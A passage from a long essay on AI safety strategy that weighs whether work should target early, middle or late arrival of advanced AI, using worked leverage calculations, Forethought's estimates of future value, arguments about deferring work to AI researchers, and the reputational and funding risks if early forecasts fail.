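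A hypothetical example shows how the two rules can give different results. Suppose early, middle and late arrival are equally likely, and a certain amount of work doubles the odds of success in whichever scenario it targets, raising the chance of success from *s* to 2*s* / (1 + *s*). Three researchers agree that more time makes success more likely, but disagree about the overall risk.

| Overall risk of catastrophe | Chance of success (early / middle / late) | Gain from work on early arrival | Gain from work on middle arrival | Gain from work on late arrival |
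|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 80% / 95% / 99% | 8.9 points | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 30% / 50% / 70% | 16.2 points | 16.7 points | 12.4 points |
| 83% | 2% / 10% / 40% | 1.9 points | 8.2 points | 17.1 points |

All three researchers see the most danger in early arrival and the best chance of success in late arrival. The optimist should work on early arrival, where the same effort does about 18 times as much good as on late arrival. The pessimist should work on late arrival, where effort does about nine times as much good as on early arrival. For the researcher who puts the risk at 50%, early and middle arrival are almost equally good, so the choice depends on the other considerations.

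Neither rule works for everyone, because effort does the most good where success and failure are both realistic. If *s* is the chance of success, the gain from a small amount of work is proportional to *s* × (1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* is 50%. Greenblatt claims that riskier worlds have more leverage, but once the chance of success in the early scenario falls well below 50%, more risk means less leverage. He acknowledges that his claim is sensitive to his views on how large the risk is.

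The example also depends on the logistic curve. Cotton-Barratt instead assumed logarithmic returns, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Under that assumption, each doubling of effort adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success, whether that chance starts at 5% or 60%. Neither rule then matters much, and the deciding factor is the smaller amount of work on early arrival. A researcher would have to be fairly confident about how hard alignment is to dismiss early arrival as hopeless, and it's difficult to see what could justify that confidence today.

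Yudkowsky's dialogue also has a warning for people who plan around late arrival because early arrival looks hopeless. When the drone project seems doomed, the investor suggests assuming that the expert's discouraging claims are false, since she can probably win only if they are. The expert answers that a person might get away with this once in a lifetime, but someone who makes a habit of it will soon be planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. If a researcher assumes that AI arrives late, that governments cooperate and that current methods work, and each has an independent 30% chance of being true, there is only a 2.7% chance that all three are. People who plan around early arrival can make the same mistake by assuming arrival in 2027, a cooperative company and a ready-to-use technique.

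### How much a future without takeover is worth

Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point may be worth more for some AI arrival dates than for others, because a future in which humans stay in control could still be bad. In Forethought's analysis, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill try to account for this when comparing full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI, takeoff is fast, and governments have made few preparations. By 2035, AI at today's level or above has had almost a decade to spread through the economy, and China may have taken the lead. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower still.

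Let *S* be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and *W* the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale from 0 (the future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The expected value of the future is then *S* × *W*. Work that raises *S* by Δ*S* adds Δ*S* × *W*, which Forethought calls takeover impact. Work that raises *W* by Δ*W* adds *S* × Δ*W*, which it calls trajectory impact. Trajectory work includes preventing coups that use AI and helping societies tell truth from falsehood.

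To estimate *W*, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that almost all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that the world must get past several obstacles to reach such a future. For each obstacle, both guessed the chance that the world would get past it, given that it had passed the earlier ones, and they multiplied these chances together. The final factor is the chance of reaching a near-best future once the world has passed all the obstacles. They set it to 1 for every date because they had no strong view about how it changes from one date to another.

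| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of the world by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
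| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Published product** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| **Recalculated product** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Values are "good enough" if people who hold them would arrive at the right values by reflecting well enough. Reflection fails if, for example, people make their values permanent before thinking them through. Compromise fails if groups with different values can't make deals that leave each group better off.

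Taylor's estimates of the risk of concentrated power show why the middle date, 2035, does well. For 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, with a 50% risk that a tiny group then controls everything. She gives the United States an 85% chance, with a 22% risk. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding that outcome. By 2035, the risk under American leadership has fallen to 10%, while China's chance of leading has risen to 30%. By 2045, China's chance is 50%, which outweighs a further fall in the American risk to 7%. The comparison with 2045 therefore depends heavily on the assumption that power is much more likely to become concentrated under Chinese leadership.

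Taylor's published product for 2045 is clearly wrong. Her figures multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, which lowers the ratio of her 2035 product to her 2045 product from 1.93 to about 1.75. MacAskill's 2045 product should be 0.042 instead of 0.043, which raises his ratio slightly, from 1.58 to 1.62. For both, 2035 still has the highest product, followed by 2027 and then 2045, though MacAskill's products for 2027 and 2045 are nearly equal. The corrections also bring the two ratios closer together.

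### How much more risk reduction early work needs

By the published numbers, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in Taylor's 2035 scenario as in her 2027 one, and 1.54 times as much in MacAskill's. Work to prevent takeover should therefore target 2027 if it can reduce the risk by at least 29% more then than in 2035, using Taylor's numbers, or 54% more using MacAskill's. For example, someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to achieve as much.

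The rule compares leverage but not how likely each date is. If arrival in 2035 is twice as likely as arrival in 2027, the requirement doubles to between 2.6 and 3.1 points. If the dates are equally likely, neglect alone could be enough to favour 2027, since growth of 10 to 25% a year made the next unit of work 2.1 to 6 times as effective if AI arrives then. But the work has to be finished in time, and the end of 2027 is now about a year away, down from almost two years when Forethought published its analysis in January 2026.

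Taylor and MacAskill warn readers not to rely on the order of the three dates. They first expected later arrival to lead to better futures, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds, partly after thinking about China. They say a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily put 2027 first. If Taylor reversed her two estimates for good enough values (57% and 65%), 2027 and 2035 would come out almost equal, at 0.240 and 0.241. Taylor calls several of her inputs "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of his figures for reflection and compromise.

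For the three invented researchers, differences of this size matter much less than their views on risk. Multiplying each gain by Taylor's recalculated value for that date still favors early arrival for the optimist and late arrival for the pessimist. Only the researcher who puts the risk at 50% gets a different result, with a near tie becoming a clear preference for middle arrival. It now scores 4.6, against 3.4 for early arrival and 1.9 for late arrival.

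### Different dates for different kinds of work

Forethought concludes that work to prevent AI takeover has the highest leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. It argues that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately should focus on the early end of that range. Forethought finds it plausible that, if AI arrives in 2027, they can reduce risk enough to outweigh the better future available if it arrives in 2035.

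Funders should focus on scenarios in which AI arrives closer to 2035. If it arrives in 2027, the field will probably be short of talented people, and there won't be time to train researchers or build organisations that could use tens of billions of dollars well. With more time, funders can expand gradually. A slower takeoff might also let them pay for large amounts of AI labour that humans can still control, which would be far easier to scale up than human labour.

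Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich if AI arrives by 2027, because of its investments in leading AI companies. Those investments would be worth less if the market crashed or other companies overtook today's leaders, and both are more likely if AI takes longer. This makes the problem worse, because the community would have more money in the scenarios where money is harder to spend. But a large funder also has to allocate its staff's time. Muehlhauser's account suggests that Coefficient is short of grantmakers' time, and an experienced grantmaker who can set up a useful project within months is in much the same position as Forethought's direct workers.

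Some projects are much more useful for one arrival date than for others. Forethought thinks that detailed plans based on techniques that are ready now are most useful if AI arrives soon. Outreach to students, support for politicians at the start of their careers, and building a strong safety community in China would take longer to have an effect. Delaney thinks that work on AI companies' internal policies also suits early arrival, but that work on US government policy is useful at almost any date.

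Forethought tentatively recommends that trajectory work focus on AI arriving in 2045. Such work matters only if people avoid a takeover, and Forethought expects them to be more likely to avoid one if AI arrives later. People would also understand the problems better by then, since researchers have studied some of the threats in depth only in the past few years, including coups that use AI and a gradual loss of human influence over society.

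The first of those reasons is weaker than it looks, because the chance of avoiding takeover can't exceed 100%. If that chance is already 80% in the 2027 scenario, better odds of survival at a later date can raise the value of trajectory work by at most 25%. They could double the value only if takeover risk in 2027 were at least 50%. Losing access to the leading AI companies could easily cancel out a gain of 25%. Forethought admits it doesn't know whether the achievable improvement, Δ*W*, is larger or smaller at later dates, and that uncertainty probably matters more than the change in *S*.

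How much trajectory work the field should do is a separate question. Greenblatt said he was most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of all work should go into improving futures without takeover, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He didn't accept either claim but was very uncertain about both. MacAskill's estimates make the first claim look plausible. His highest value for *W* is 0.068, so there is room in principle to make the future more than 14 times as good, whereas raising *S* from 80% to 100% would make it only 1.25 times as good in expectation. Taylor's estimates leave room for less than a fourfold improvement. But MacAskill and Taylor estimated only how good the future would be by default, not how much anyone's work could improve it.

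## Whether long-term work can wait

If AI arrives late, people will have more years to prepare for it. A reader of Delaney's post found this the most relevant consideration. Delaying work for late arrival does little harm, but work for early arrival has to happen now, so it makes sense to do the urgent work first and the slow work later, if AI has not arrived by then. Someone could accept this and still think that late arrival is more likely and that effort aimed at it does just as much good, because the argument is only about the order of the work.

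Delaney makes a similar point about option value, the advantage of being able to change plans. People who prepare for 2028 still have time to make a new plan if progress slows down, but those who prepare for 2040 may not if it speeds up. He allows an exception for plans such as community building, which take years of successive effort that nobody can rush at the end.

For an individual, the slower option is sometimes more flexible. A PhD student can leave within a week if AI progress speeds up, but someone who skipped the PhD would need longer to get into a program if progress slowed. This flexibility helps only if signs of faster progress appear well before advanced AI arrives.

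Deferring long-term work also requires a way to tell when to start it. Ord warns in his Forethought essay that the uncertainty about dates probably won't clear up until events are upon us. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in each year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance of arrival within five years is 41% today, and if AI hasn't arrived by 2036, it will be 41% then too. A field that does only urgent work whenever the five-year chance is that high will never start slow work. On this forecast, there is a 35% chance that AI takes more than ten years, and the field would spend that whole decade preparing for the next few years. Setting aside a fixed share of people for slow work avoids the problem because nobody has to judge when to begin.

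### Work that takes calendar time

Suppose a research field has 100 people and can grow by 20% a year. In ten years it will have about 620 people if it starts growing now, or about 250 if it waits five years to start.

| After ten years | 20% growth from the start | 20% growth after five years | 44% growth after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 619 | 249 | 619 |
| People with at least five years' experience | 249 | 100 | 100 |
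| Total person-years of work | 2,596 | 1,244 | 1,680 |

These figures assume that nobody leaves and that recruits join at the end of each year. The last column shows how fast the late starter would have to grow to catch up. Growth of 44% a year isn't absurd, since McAleese's headcounts imply that AI safety grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. With enough money, the late starter might therefore catch up in headcount, but it would still be short of experienced people. Each of them would have about five newcomers to supervise, compared with one or two in the field that started early.

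The example leaves out the downside of growth if AI arrives early. Recruiting in 2027 takes senior people away from urgent work, and if AI arrives in 2028, the recruits will have contributed very little. The deferral argument is right about this, and its only error is the assumption that the field could grow just as much later with the same effort.

AI may not shorten human training by much. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord points out that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it. AI also doesn't speed up the mental processing during sleep and breaks that he thinks leads to many scientific breakthroughs. Government careers take even longer. Someone who joins a ministry in 2027 could be running a department by 2040, but someone who joins in 2035 almost certainly couldn't.

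Ord expects the United States and China to be more willing to agree to a treaty once they can see the danger in existing AI systems and don't have to extrapolate. If so, some of the negotiating can wait, but work on ways of checking compliance may have to start earlier. For example, he mentions chips that report their own location. Governments could rely on these only after manufacturers had designed them and data centres had replaced most of their older chips.

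Foundational theory suffers most from a late start when each question depends on the previous result. If a programme needs eight such steps and each takes a year, a team that starts in 2032 instead of 2027 will finish in 2040 instead of 2035, however many people join it. This calculation assumes that people, rather than AI, do all the work.

### Leaving the work to AI

In another version of the deferral argument, people leave work for AI systems to do. Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author make this case for research on AI strategy in *Which questions can't we punt?* They expect AI eventually to give humanity 100 times its present capacity for such research, perhaps in about five years, with a rough range of 1.5 to 15 years. If nobody needs to answer a question before then, research on it today could be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems. They would focus on decisions that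 people have to make sooner.

Ord agreed that the argument would work if people could be certain which topics AI would cover in time, and he calculated how uncertainty changes it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will do no appreciable work on it. The value of working on the question today then falls by about half. If the chance that AI will do the work is 90%, the value falls to about a tenth. If returns are logarithmic, people should still do half as much work on the question in the first case as on an equally important one that AI won't work on, and a tenth as much in the second.

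Ord thinks it is hard to be more than 90% sure. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the best systems, or might need an answer early enough to persuade others of it. AI could also become very good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy. In the discussion of the essay, Cotton-Barratt thought 90% was often reasonable. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that there would be much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

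He also doubted that a simple discount was the right approach. Work on a late-stage question today mostly helps in worlds where AI assistance doesn't come in time, so its value depends on how much it could achieve in those worlds. He thinks those worlds look significantly worse but doesn't know whether effort does more good there. Ord accepted this as technically correct but wasn't sure what difference it makes.

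Another commenter noted that strategy is one of the most purely intellectual kinds of work, whereas preparation that depends on other inputs can have built-in delays. The commenter gave the example of monitoring and defences against biological threats. Even if an AI wrote an excellent plan for these defences, people would still have to build them.

### Unfinished research that AI could take up

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, posted on LessWrong six days after *AI 2027* came out, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues instead that the prospect of AI researchers is a reason to start long-term work now. Suppose a line of theory would take people thirty years to finish and AI arrives in three. People will have made only a small start, but they could use it to direct the first capable AI researchers. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which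 research to pursue.

Nesov wants as much partial progress as possible before takeoff, because how well people can direct an AI along a line of research depends on how well they already understand it. He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and AI control are more likely to be useful soon anyway. His argument doesn't require late arrival to be likely. If he is right, theory also helps prepare for early arrival and shouldn't be counted only as preparation for the 2040s.

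Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that preparing research to hand over to AI implies different priorities from finishing it. Company leaders, or AI agents they defer to, may decide what the AI workforce does, and they probably won't have it pursue a theory they don't respect. Theorists should therefore build credibility and develop a widely accepted account of how their research would help. They should also prepare to supervise AI agents, which may for a time be good at carrying out research but bad at managing it. Jurkovic would postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering is cheap.

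John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thought Jurkovic was focusing on the wrong decision-makers. He argued that if even one leading company sells access to its models, theorists can use them themselves, provided they have the skill. Thane Ruthenis wasn't confident that companies would keep selling access to their best models. They might stop once the models became too dangerous to release, or more profitable to use in-house. If progress was accelerating, even a 90-day delay in release could leave outsiders with far weaker systems.

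Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, guessed that early arrival makes long-term research about ten times less useful. He argued that theory takes time away from governance and from monitoring existing systems. Current work on agent foundations might also be misguided, and passing it on could then entrench bad ideas. He also suspected that theorists might like Nesov's argument because it lets them carry on as before. His factor of ten matches Ord's discount for a 90% chance that AI does the work anyway, but it rests on different doubts, and nobody has measured it. A tenfold loss would justify moving most people out of theory, though perhaps not the few who are far better at it than at anything else.

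David Manheim supported Nesov on different grounds, arguing that superintelligence might come long after an early form of AGI, and that aligning the early systems wouldn't necessarily solve the problem for the later ones. If AI research becomes automated in 2028 but superintelligence takes until 2040, theorists have twelve more years than they thought, with AI to help them. This argument depends on a slow takeoff, since theorists wouldn't have those extra years if superintelligence followed within months.

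### AI systems doing alignment research in 2026

Nesov was writing about AI researchers that didn't yet exist, but by 2026 there was evidence to test his argument against. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the improvement didn't carry over to production models.

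Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a broader test in August. Teams of five AI agents tried to train small models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

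The same study also bears on Nesov's argument, because Chen and colleagues gave some of the agents a human idea to start from. Thirty runs that began this way did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But all sixty could read the same survey of published research. When the researchers took the survey away in a separate test on sycophancy, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%. That comparison used only one run of each kind, but it suggests that a body of literature may help AI agents do research even if one more idea from an expert doesn't.

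The literature also narrowed what the agents tried. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one approach, which built on a 2023 paper. This is some support for Nesov's belief that existing research can steer AI researchers, and equally for Charbel-Raphaël's worry that it could steer them badly.

All of these tasks gave the agents a score to raise. Agents did much worse without one. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) lists among the causes poor judgement of what was good enough to publish and a failure to back out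 of unpromising approaches. Two papers are a small sample, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied how people direct AI agents in creating benchmarks, also found in October that humans still matter most in coming up with ideas.

Evidence on how useful AI is for agent foundations research is mostly anecdotal. In a 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a theorist who tries AI on this work nearly every day with a colleague called it "almost always useless" for anything novel. The theorist said it was good at finding known facts and sometimes completed a technical proof that needed no new concept. Asked about the newest models, the colleague said it was too early to tell. By October, a researcher in a training programme had published *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), on how people can end up in bad equilibria with their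 future selves. The researcher developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI.

Recent results in mathematics show how quickly this could change. Willison (2026) reported in August that an internal version of OpenAI's next model had solved ten problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. AI systems had also solved three of 50 open problems that Epoch AI chose because professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve them. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), Epoch said those solutions applied known techniques and introduced no new theory. Theorists who mostly prove stated conjectures may therefore have good reason to wait. The OpenAI result also fits Ruthenis's concern, since outsiders couldn't yet use the model that produced it.

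Finding good concepts is harder to hand over to AI, partly because it's harder to tell when an AI has done it well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as choosing research directions. Training an AI to win human approval on these tasks would leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of the same AI would also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

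As AI gets better at research, it becomes more likely that AI could finish what people start, which supports Nesov's argument, but also that it could have started without them, which weakens it. Human preparation is most valuable while AI can complete a line of research but can't yet choose a good one. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that AI may already be past that stage on problems with a reliable score. In agent foundations, AI apparently hadn't reached that stage by mid-2026. Nobody knows how long the stage will last, and if it lasts only a few months, even an excellent unfinished theory won't be a useful guide for long.

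AI can also free researchers for long-term work. Anthropic gives this as a reason for automating well-specified problems, since working on them takes researchers' time away from "vaguer, riskier bets". If agents do more of the urgent experiments, researchers will have more time for theory.

### What can wait

Leaving work to AI helps least if advanced AI arrives late. If nobody can automate AI research before 2040, safety research will depend partly on people until then, and a field that stopped recruiting in 2027 would be short of them. Existing AI systems already do some of the work, so the field might need fewer than the 620 people in the example. But it would still need experienced people to choose problems and check results, and it would have too few of them if it started recruiting late.

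The case for starting now is weaker for research tailored to late arrival than for general training. The Multiplier post on AI timelines, *Timelines to what?*, calls the master's degree in its example a relatively flexible investment, whereas researchers preparing for late arrival have to guess what the world will look like, which people in 2035 will already know.

Some questions about the distant future need attention now because they bear on choices that will be made early. *Which questions can't we punt?* (Cotton-Barratt et al.) recommends postponing the design of laws for life alongside superintelligent agents and of rules for dividing up galaxies. It recommends working now on decisions that will be hard to reverse, and building coalitions around ideas that people will need to have accepted in advance. On the moral status of AI systems, for example, it suggests studying which early decisions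 might be hard to undo, but leaving for later exactly how companies should respond to what a model reports about itself. It also recommends a low-effort first attempt at most postponed questions, in case AI help doesn't come.

| Kind of work | What can mostly wait | What should start now |
|---|---|---|
| Research community | Specialists in methods that may not last | Steady recruitment and mentoring |
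| Government careers | Detailed plans for a distant administration | Entry to careers that take a decade |
| Treaties | Final terms | Verification technology and trusted contacts |
| Foundational theory | Routine proofs and heavy engineering | New concepts and ways to check AI's research |
| Strategy for superintelligence | Detailed laws and rules for space | Choices that will be hard to reverse |

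The third column supports starting long-term work now, and most of that work can start small. Developing verification technology for a treaty might take a few dozen engineers this year, and a theory that requires eight steps in sequence needs only enough people for the first. The case for working on new concepts is the least certain, because AI could learn to produce them sooner than the theorists' experience suggests. The case for recruitment is more certain, because recruiting becomes unnecessary only if AI replaces experienced researchers' judgement as well as their labour.

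## What work aimed at early arrival does if AI arrives late

Much current AI safety work assumes that advanced AI is close. If it takes until 2040, some of that work will still be useful, and some may have made things worse. Greenblatt expects this work to stay fairly useful and do little harm, though he says the people doing it should still consider its downsides if AI arrives late. He thinks work designed for late arrival tends to be less useful if AI arrives early.

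The length of the projects gives him some support. A two-year project will be finished whether AI arrives in 2029 or 2040, so the main risk is that it becomes outdated. A ten-year project may also be unfinished when AI arrives. Half-finished work, such as a partly negotiated treaty, usually does much less than half the good of the completed version, though the unfinished theory that Nesov hopes AI researchers could take up is an exception.

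### How much value has to carry over

In the earlier example, effort was split 70/20/10 and leverage was 3:2:1. The field was overconcentrated on early arrival if none of its work transferred, but not if early-arrival work kept half its value in the other two scenarios. The conclusion changes at some fraction between zero and one half.

Let *t* be the share of its value that early-arrival work keeps if AI arrives later. The next unit of that work is then worth 90/70 + 80 × *t* / (20 + 70 × *t*) + 30 × *t* / (10 + 70 × *t*), and the next unit of work aimed at the middle scenario is worth 80 / (20 + 70 × *t*). The two are equal when *t* is about 0.26.

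On those assumptions, early-arrival work needs to keep only about a quarter of its value to justify a split that otherwise looks badly lopsided. Over eight years, that allows a loss of up to about 16% a year, whereas work that loses half its value every year would have less than 1% left.

### What goes out of date

Evaluations of current models probably go out of date fastest. A test is of little use once every new model passes it, and FrontierMath went from very hard to nearly solved in less than two years. A change in how AI works could make evaluations even less useful. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Consider chilling out in 2028* named AI that learns on the job by updating its own weights as a capability still to come. Evaluators who tested such a system before its release would not see how it changed afterward.

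The people who write tests can stay useful for much longer than the tests themselves. The tests that METR's team ran on GPT-4 are useless now, but the team's report on Anthropic reshaped forecasts in 2026. This one success may not be typical, because evaluation groups that closed would be harder to find.

Plans that depend on today's leading AI companies stop being useful if those companies lose their lead. In his Forethought essay, Ord imagines that by 2035 a burst bubble has eliminated the companies that expanded too fast, or that China has invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's biggest source of chips. In either case, a researcher's contacts at OpenAI would be of little use, but a safety policy would still have some value if other companies had copied it or a regulator had written it into law.

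*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* goes further and argues that influence from inside companies and governments was already failing. Its examples include OpenAI ending its superalignment team and the British government renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The second example is weaker than it looks because the renamed institute later gave £27 million to alignment research.

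Relations with the current US administration will end in January 2029, and they are already poor in places. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism. Statutes and well-staffed agencies can outlast several presidents, unlike personal access to an official, which ends when that official leaves. If people in AI safety became closely identified with one administration, the next might also be less willing to listen to them.

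General research skill keeps its value best. Someone who learns to design careful experiments in 2027 will still know how in 2037, even if the models are completely different. Automated AI research could make that skill obsolete, but not for at least ten years if AI arrives late.

Greenblatt is therefore probably right about work that also trains people or builds an organisation, and wrong about work that produces only a test result or a contact. Nobody has measured how much of the field's work is of each kind. With little effort, a funder could make urgent work more likely to stay useful if AI arrives late, by asking each applicant to say who will learn something from the project.

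### A policy that outlasts its forecast

Some work aimed at early arrival has lasting effects that could do harm if AI arrives late. US controls on exports of advanced chips to China make sense if AI arrives soon, since China has little time to replace what it can't buy. Ord warns that by 2035 the controls may have backfired, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and it would have had 13 years to develop one. He says the White House considered this effect when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines.

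Whether the controls will backfire is still unknown, and the White House wrote them, not the safety field. But they illustrate how a measure can help in one scenario and do harm in another. For such measures *t* is negative, which the calculation above doesn't allow for. An expiry date would help, because politicians would have to decide again once they knew more.

### If 2027 passes quietly

Ord also worries that if many years pass without the changes that people in AI safety talked about, the public may regard their ideas as discredited, and they may lose much of their power. He thinks most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope they hear it as a median. He expects some of this reaction in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027*.

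The field now has more trust to lose. In September 2026, Garfinkle wrote in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that the warning was old but more people were now scared enough to believe it.

If 2027 ends without automated AI research, opinions should change less than they probably will. Suppose one forecaster gave it a 40% chance of arriving before 2028 and another gave it 5%, which means they gave 60% and 95% chances that it wouldn't. If it doesn't arrive, someone who had trusted them equally should lower the probability that the first is right from 50% to 39% (60 / 155). A forecaster who calls arrival in 2027 likely, as the AI Futures Project did in November 2026, should lose more trust. If the first forecaster had said 70%, the probability should fall to 24%. The Project's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, a condition the public is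 likely to forget.

Few people reason this way. Valentine, a long-time member of the LessWrong community, thinks most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either no chance or a certainty. If so, publicity about an unlikely early date can move them straight from dismissing disaster to believing it is certain.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that very early dates get too much coverage. He thought there was a good reason for this, because governments have to act now if AI will arrive that early. But he expected many people to conclude that the field had confidently predicted early arrival, and that this would lead to conflict. He offered to help anyone who wanted to produce something like *AI 2027* for later dates.

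Another participant doubted that strategy explained the coverage of early dates at all. This participant argued that early forecasts spread better than late ones regardless of merit, and that the resulting bias is unlikely to match the extra attention early dates deserve. They recommended correcting for the bias first, then deciding how much extra attention is warranted.

### Valentine's proposal for 2028

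*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, June 2025) proposed that if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in mid-2025, the community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level.

Valentine wasn't asking anyone to change course before 2028, and supported the warnings others were publishing. The proposal would no longer apply if people had solved the problem by then, or if a catastrophe was under way. Valentine couldn't say precisely what "basically like it does today" meant and asked readers to help define it.

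Part of Valentine's reasoning was that the community had spent two decades trying to frighten people into action. Valentine argued that fear helps in an immediate emergency, but when a danger unfolds over decades, it leaves people no safer and also exhausted. Valentine blamed this strategy for burnout, deceit about the purpose of some projects, and a habit of thinking that the ends justify the means. More speculatively, the post suggested that some people's sense of doom comes from emotional pain in early childhood.

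Most of the objections were about the date. Habryka said that the people he knew with reasonably short timelines mostly thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so a test in 2028 made no sense under about 80% of the predictions on record. Kokotajlo said he had honestly believed the dates in *AI 2027*, but he now gave even odds of arrival by the end of 2028. So even on his forecast, advanced AI would probably not have arrived by January 2028.

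Others suggested better tests. One commenter proposed 2032 or 2034, because companies probably can't keep increasing computing power at the current rate beyond about 2030. Another expected an earlier sign, saying that progress would probably slow if nobody had decided by 2027 or 2028 to build training systems that draw five gigawatts.

If AI in 2028 looks much as it did in 2025, people will have learned that superintelligence is arriving later, but almost nothing about how dangerous it will be. That delay would be a poor reason for the field to worry less about the risk, and the same is true for any other date.

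One commenter thought people should rest more now and work hardest as AI's arrival gets close, while a few always work as though it were near. Another, who had worked as hard as possible since around 2015, didn't expect to change pace if AI came five years sooner or fifteen years later.

Valentine conceded that the post hadn't engaged with people's forecasts, but still wanted to know what anyone could observe by 2028 that would distinguish growing danger from growing fear. METR's report partly answers this, because researchers' anxiety doesn't raise benchmark scores. The report also makes the original condition unlikely to be met, since 2028 will probably not look like 2025 if Anthropic's models are improving at twice their former pace.

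### Whether early dates justify racing

Critics accuse Anthropic and other companies of using forecasts that AI will arrive early to justify racing, which makes AI arrive sooner. This is the most serious of the alleged harms.

One commenter replied that these companies can't voluntarily slow down, so their justifications make no difference. Another answered that employees chose to join and keep choosing to stay, and that people who fund or support these companies in the hope of reducing risk are also making a choice.

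This last answer implies that the harm is likely to come from helping the leading developers. A company that expects large profits has reason to continue even if AI isn't imminent, but it needs talented staff, some of whom might refuse to work there if they didn't think AI was imminent. Outside auditors and theorists help a company much less in this way, so Greenblatt's claim of little harm is more convincing for them than for people who join, finance or advise the leading developers.

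Valentine suspects that much of the past two decades' work either had no effect on AI timelines or shortened them. For example, Valentine says the main contribution of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, may have been to help inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. This is an opinion, and somebody else might have founded a similar company. But if it is even partly true, the harm is greatest in worlds where AI would otherwise have arrived late, because timelines could be shortened most there.

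### When the money depends on AI companies

Late arrival could also leave AI safety work short of money. Much of its funding depends on shares that are valuable because investors expect AI to keep improving, so a slowdown could both delay advanced AI and shrink the safety budget.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed on the stock market, according to Stan. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes Anthropic's listing since then, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Olson reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund and that its founders have promised to give away 80% of their own. At the listing valuation, the 5% is worth $75 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI was worth about $130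 billion in October 2026.

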